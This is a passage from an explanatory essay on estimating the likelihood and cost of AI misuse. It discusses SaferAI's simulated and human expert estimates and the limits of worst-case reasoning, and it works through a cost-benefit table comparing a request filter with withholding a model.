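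Critics can also say that a figure such as $102 million makes guesswork look like measurement. Giving a range is a good answer if the range reflects the real uncertainty, but the simulated experts' ranges were too narrow in some scenarios, and a narrow range looks even more authoritative than a single figure. Outside review helps only a little. SaferAI once falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that experts can spot badly wrong figures, at least in cybersecurity, but it does not show that the figures they accept are right.

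The better reason to give numbers is that readers can challenge and correct them, as with Poppe's laptop figures. They can do so only if the report states its assumptions, which SaferAI's report does in unusual detail.

Disagreement among experts is a problem if the analyst hides it. Averaging 33% and 60% gives about 47%, which neither group in the workshop believed. SaferAI's simulations avoid this by drawing all the figures in each run from a single expert, so the results preserve the difference between optimists and pessimists. The disagreement was perhaps the workshop's most useful finding, because it suggested the experiment that would settle the matter, in which people standing in for criminals are given a model and a realistic task instead of a puzzle.

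A low estimate could also become an excuse to do nothing. A company that relied on SaferAI's simulated experts could have estimated less than a tenth of the increase that the human experts expected. Even if the likelihood is low, the risk can be large. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $100 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year, about the same as the ransomware scenario without AI. An average also hides how bad the worst outcomes are, and SaferAI recommends modelling those separately because experts find them hard to include in a best guess. Reporting the top of the range next to the best estimate would make a low figure harder to misuse.

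Assuming the worst, as NIST allows, avoids the need for a best estimate and is useful for finding weaknesses and deciding what to prepare for. But it justifies almost any precaution against a severe enough harm, whatever the precaution costs, so it can't help anyone choose between precautions.

### Decisions with and without a likelihood

Some decisions come out the same wherever in the plausible range the likelihood lies. Suppose experts agree only that the chance of a catastrophe through misuse of a certain model is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year, and that it would cost $100 billion. The developer is considering a filter for dangerous requests and, as a separate choice, withholding the model from the public:

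| | Filter | Withholding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year, including lost benefits | $1 million | $200 million |
| Reduction in likelihood | 25% | 80% |
| Expected saving per year if the likelihood is 1 in 10,000 | $2.5 million | $8 million |
| Expected saving per year if the likelihood is 1 in 100 | $250 million | $800 million |

The filter is worth its cost at both ends of the likelihood range, so the developer can install it without waiting for a better estimate. Withholding the model would cost 25 times what it saves at the low end, but save four times what it costs at the high end. That decision therefore depends on how likely misuse is, and a worst-case analysis could settle it only by assuming a likelihood instead of estimating one.

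The developer still does not need an exact figure. Withholding the model breaks even at a likelihood of one in 400 a year ($200 million divided by 80% of $100 billion), so the experts only have to judge whether the actual likelihood is higher or lower. People who think an irreversible catastrophe deserves more weight than its expected cost would set a lower threshold, and they can say how much lower.

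The case for the filter depends on the low end of the range. If the likelihood could be as low as one in 100,000, the filter might save only $250,000 a year, a quarter of its cost, and the developer would need an estimate to decide about the filter as well.
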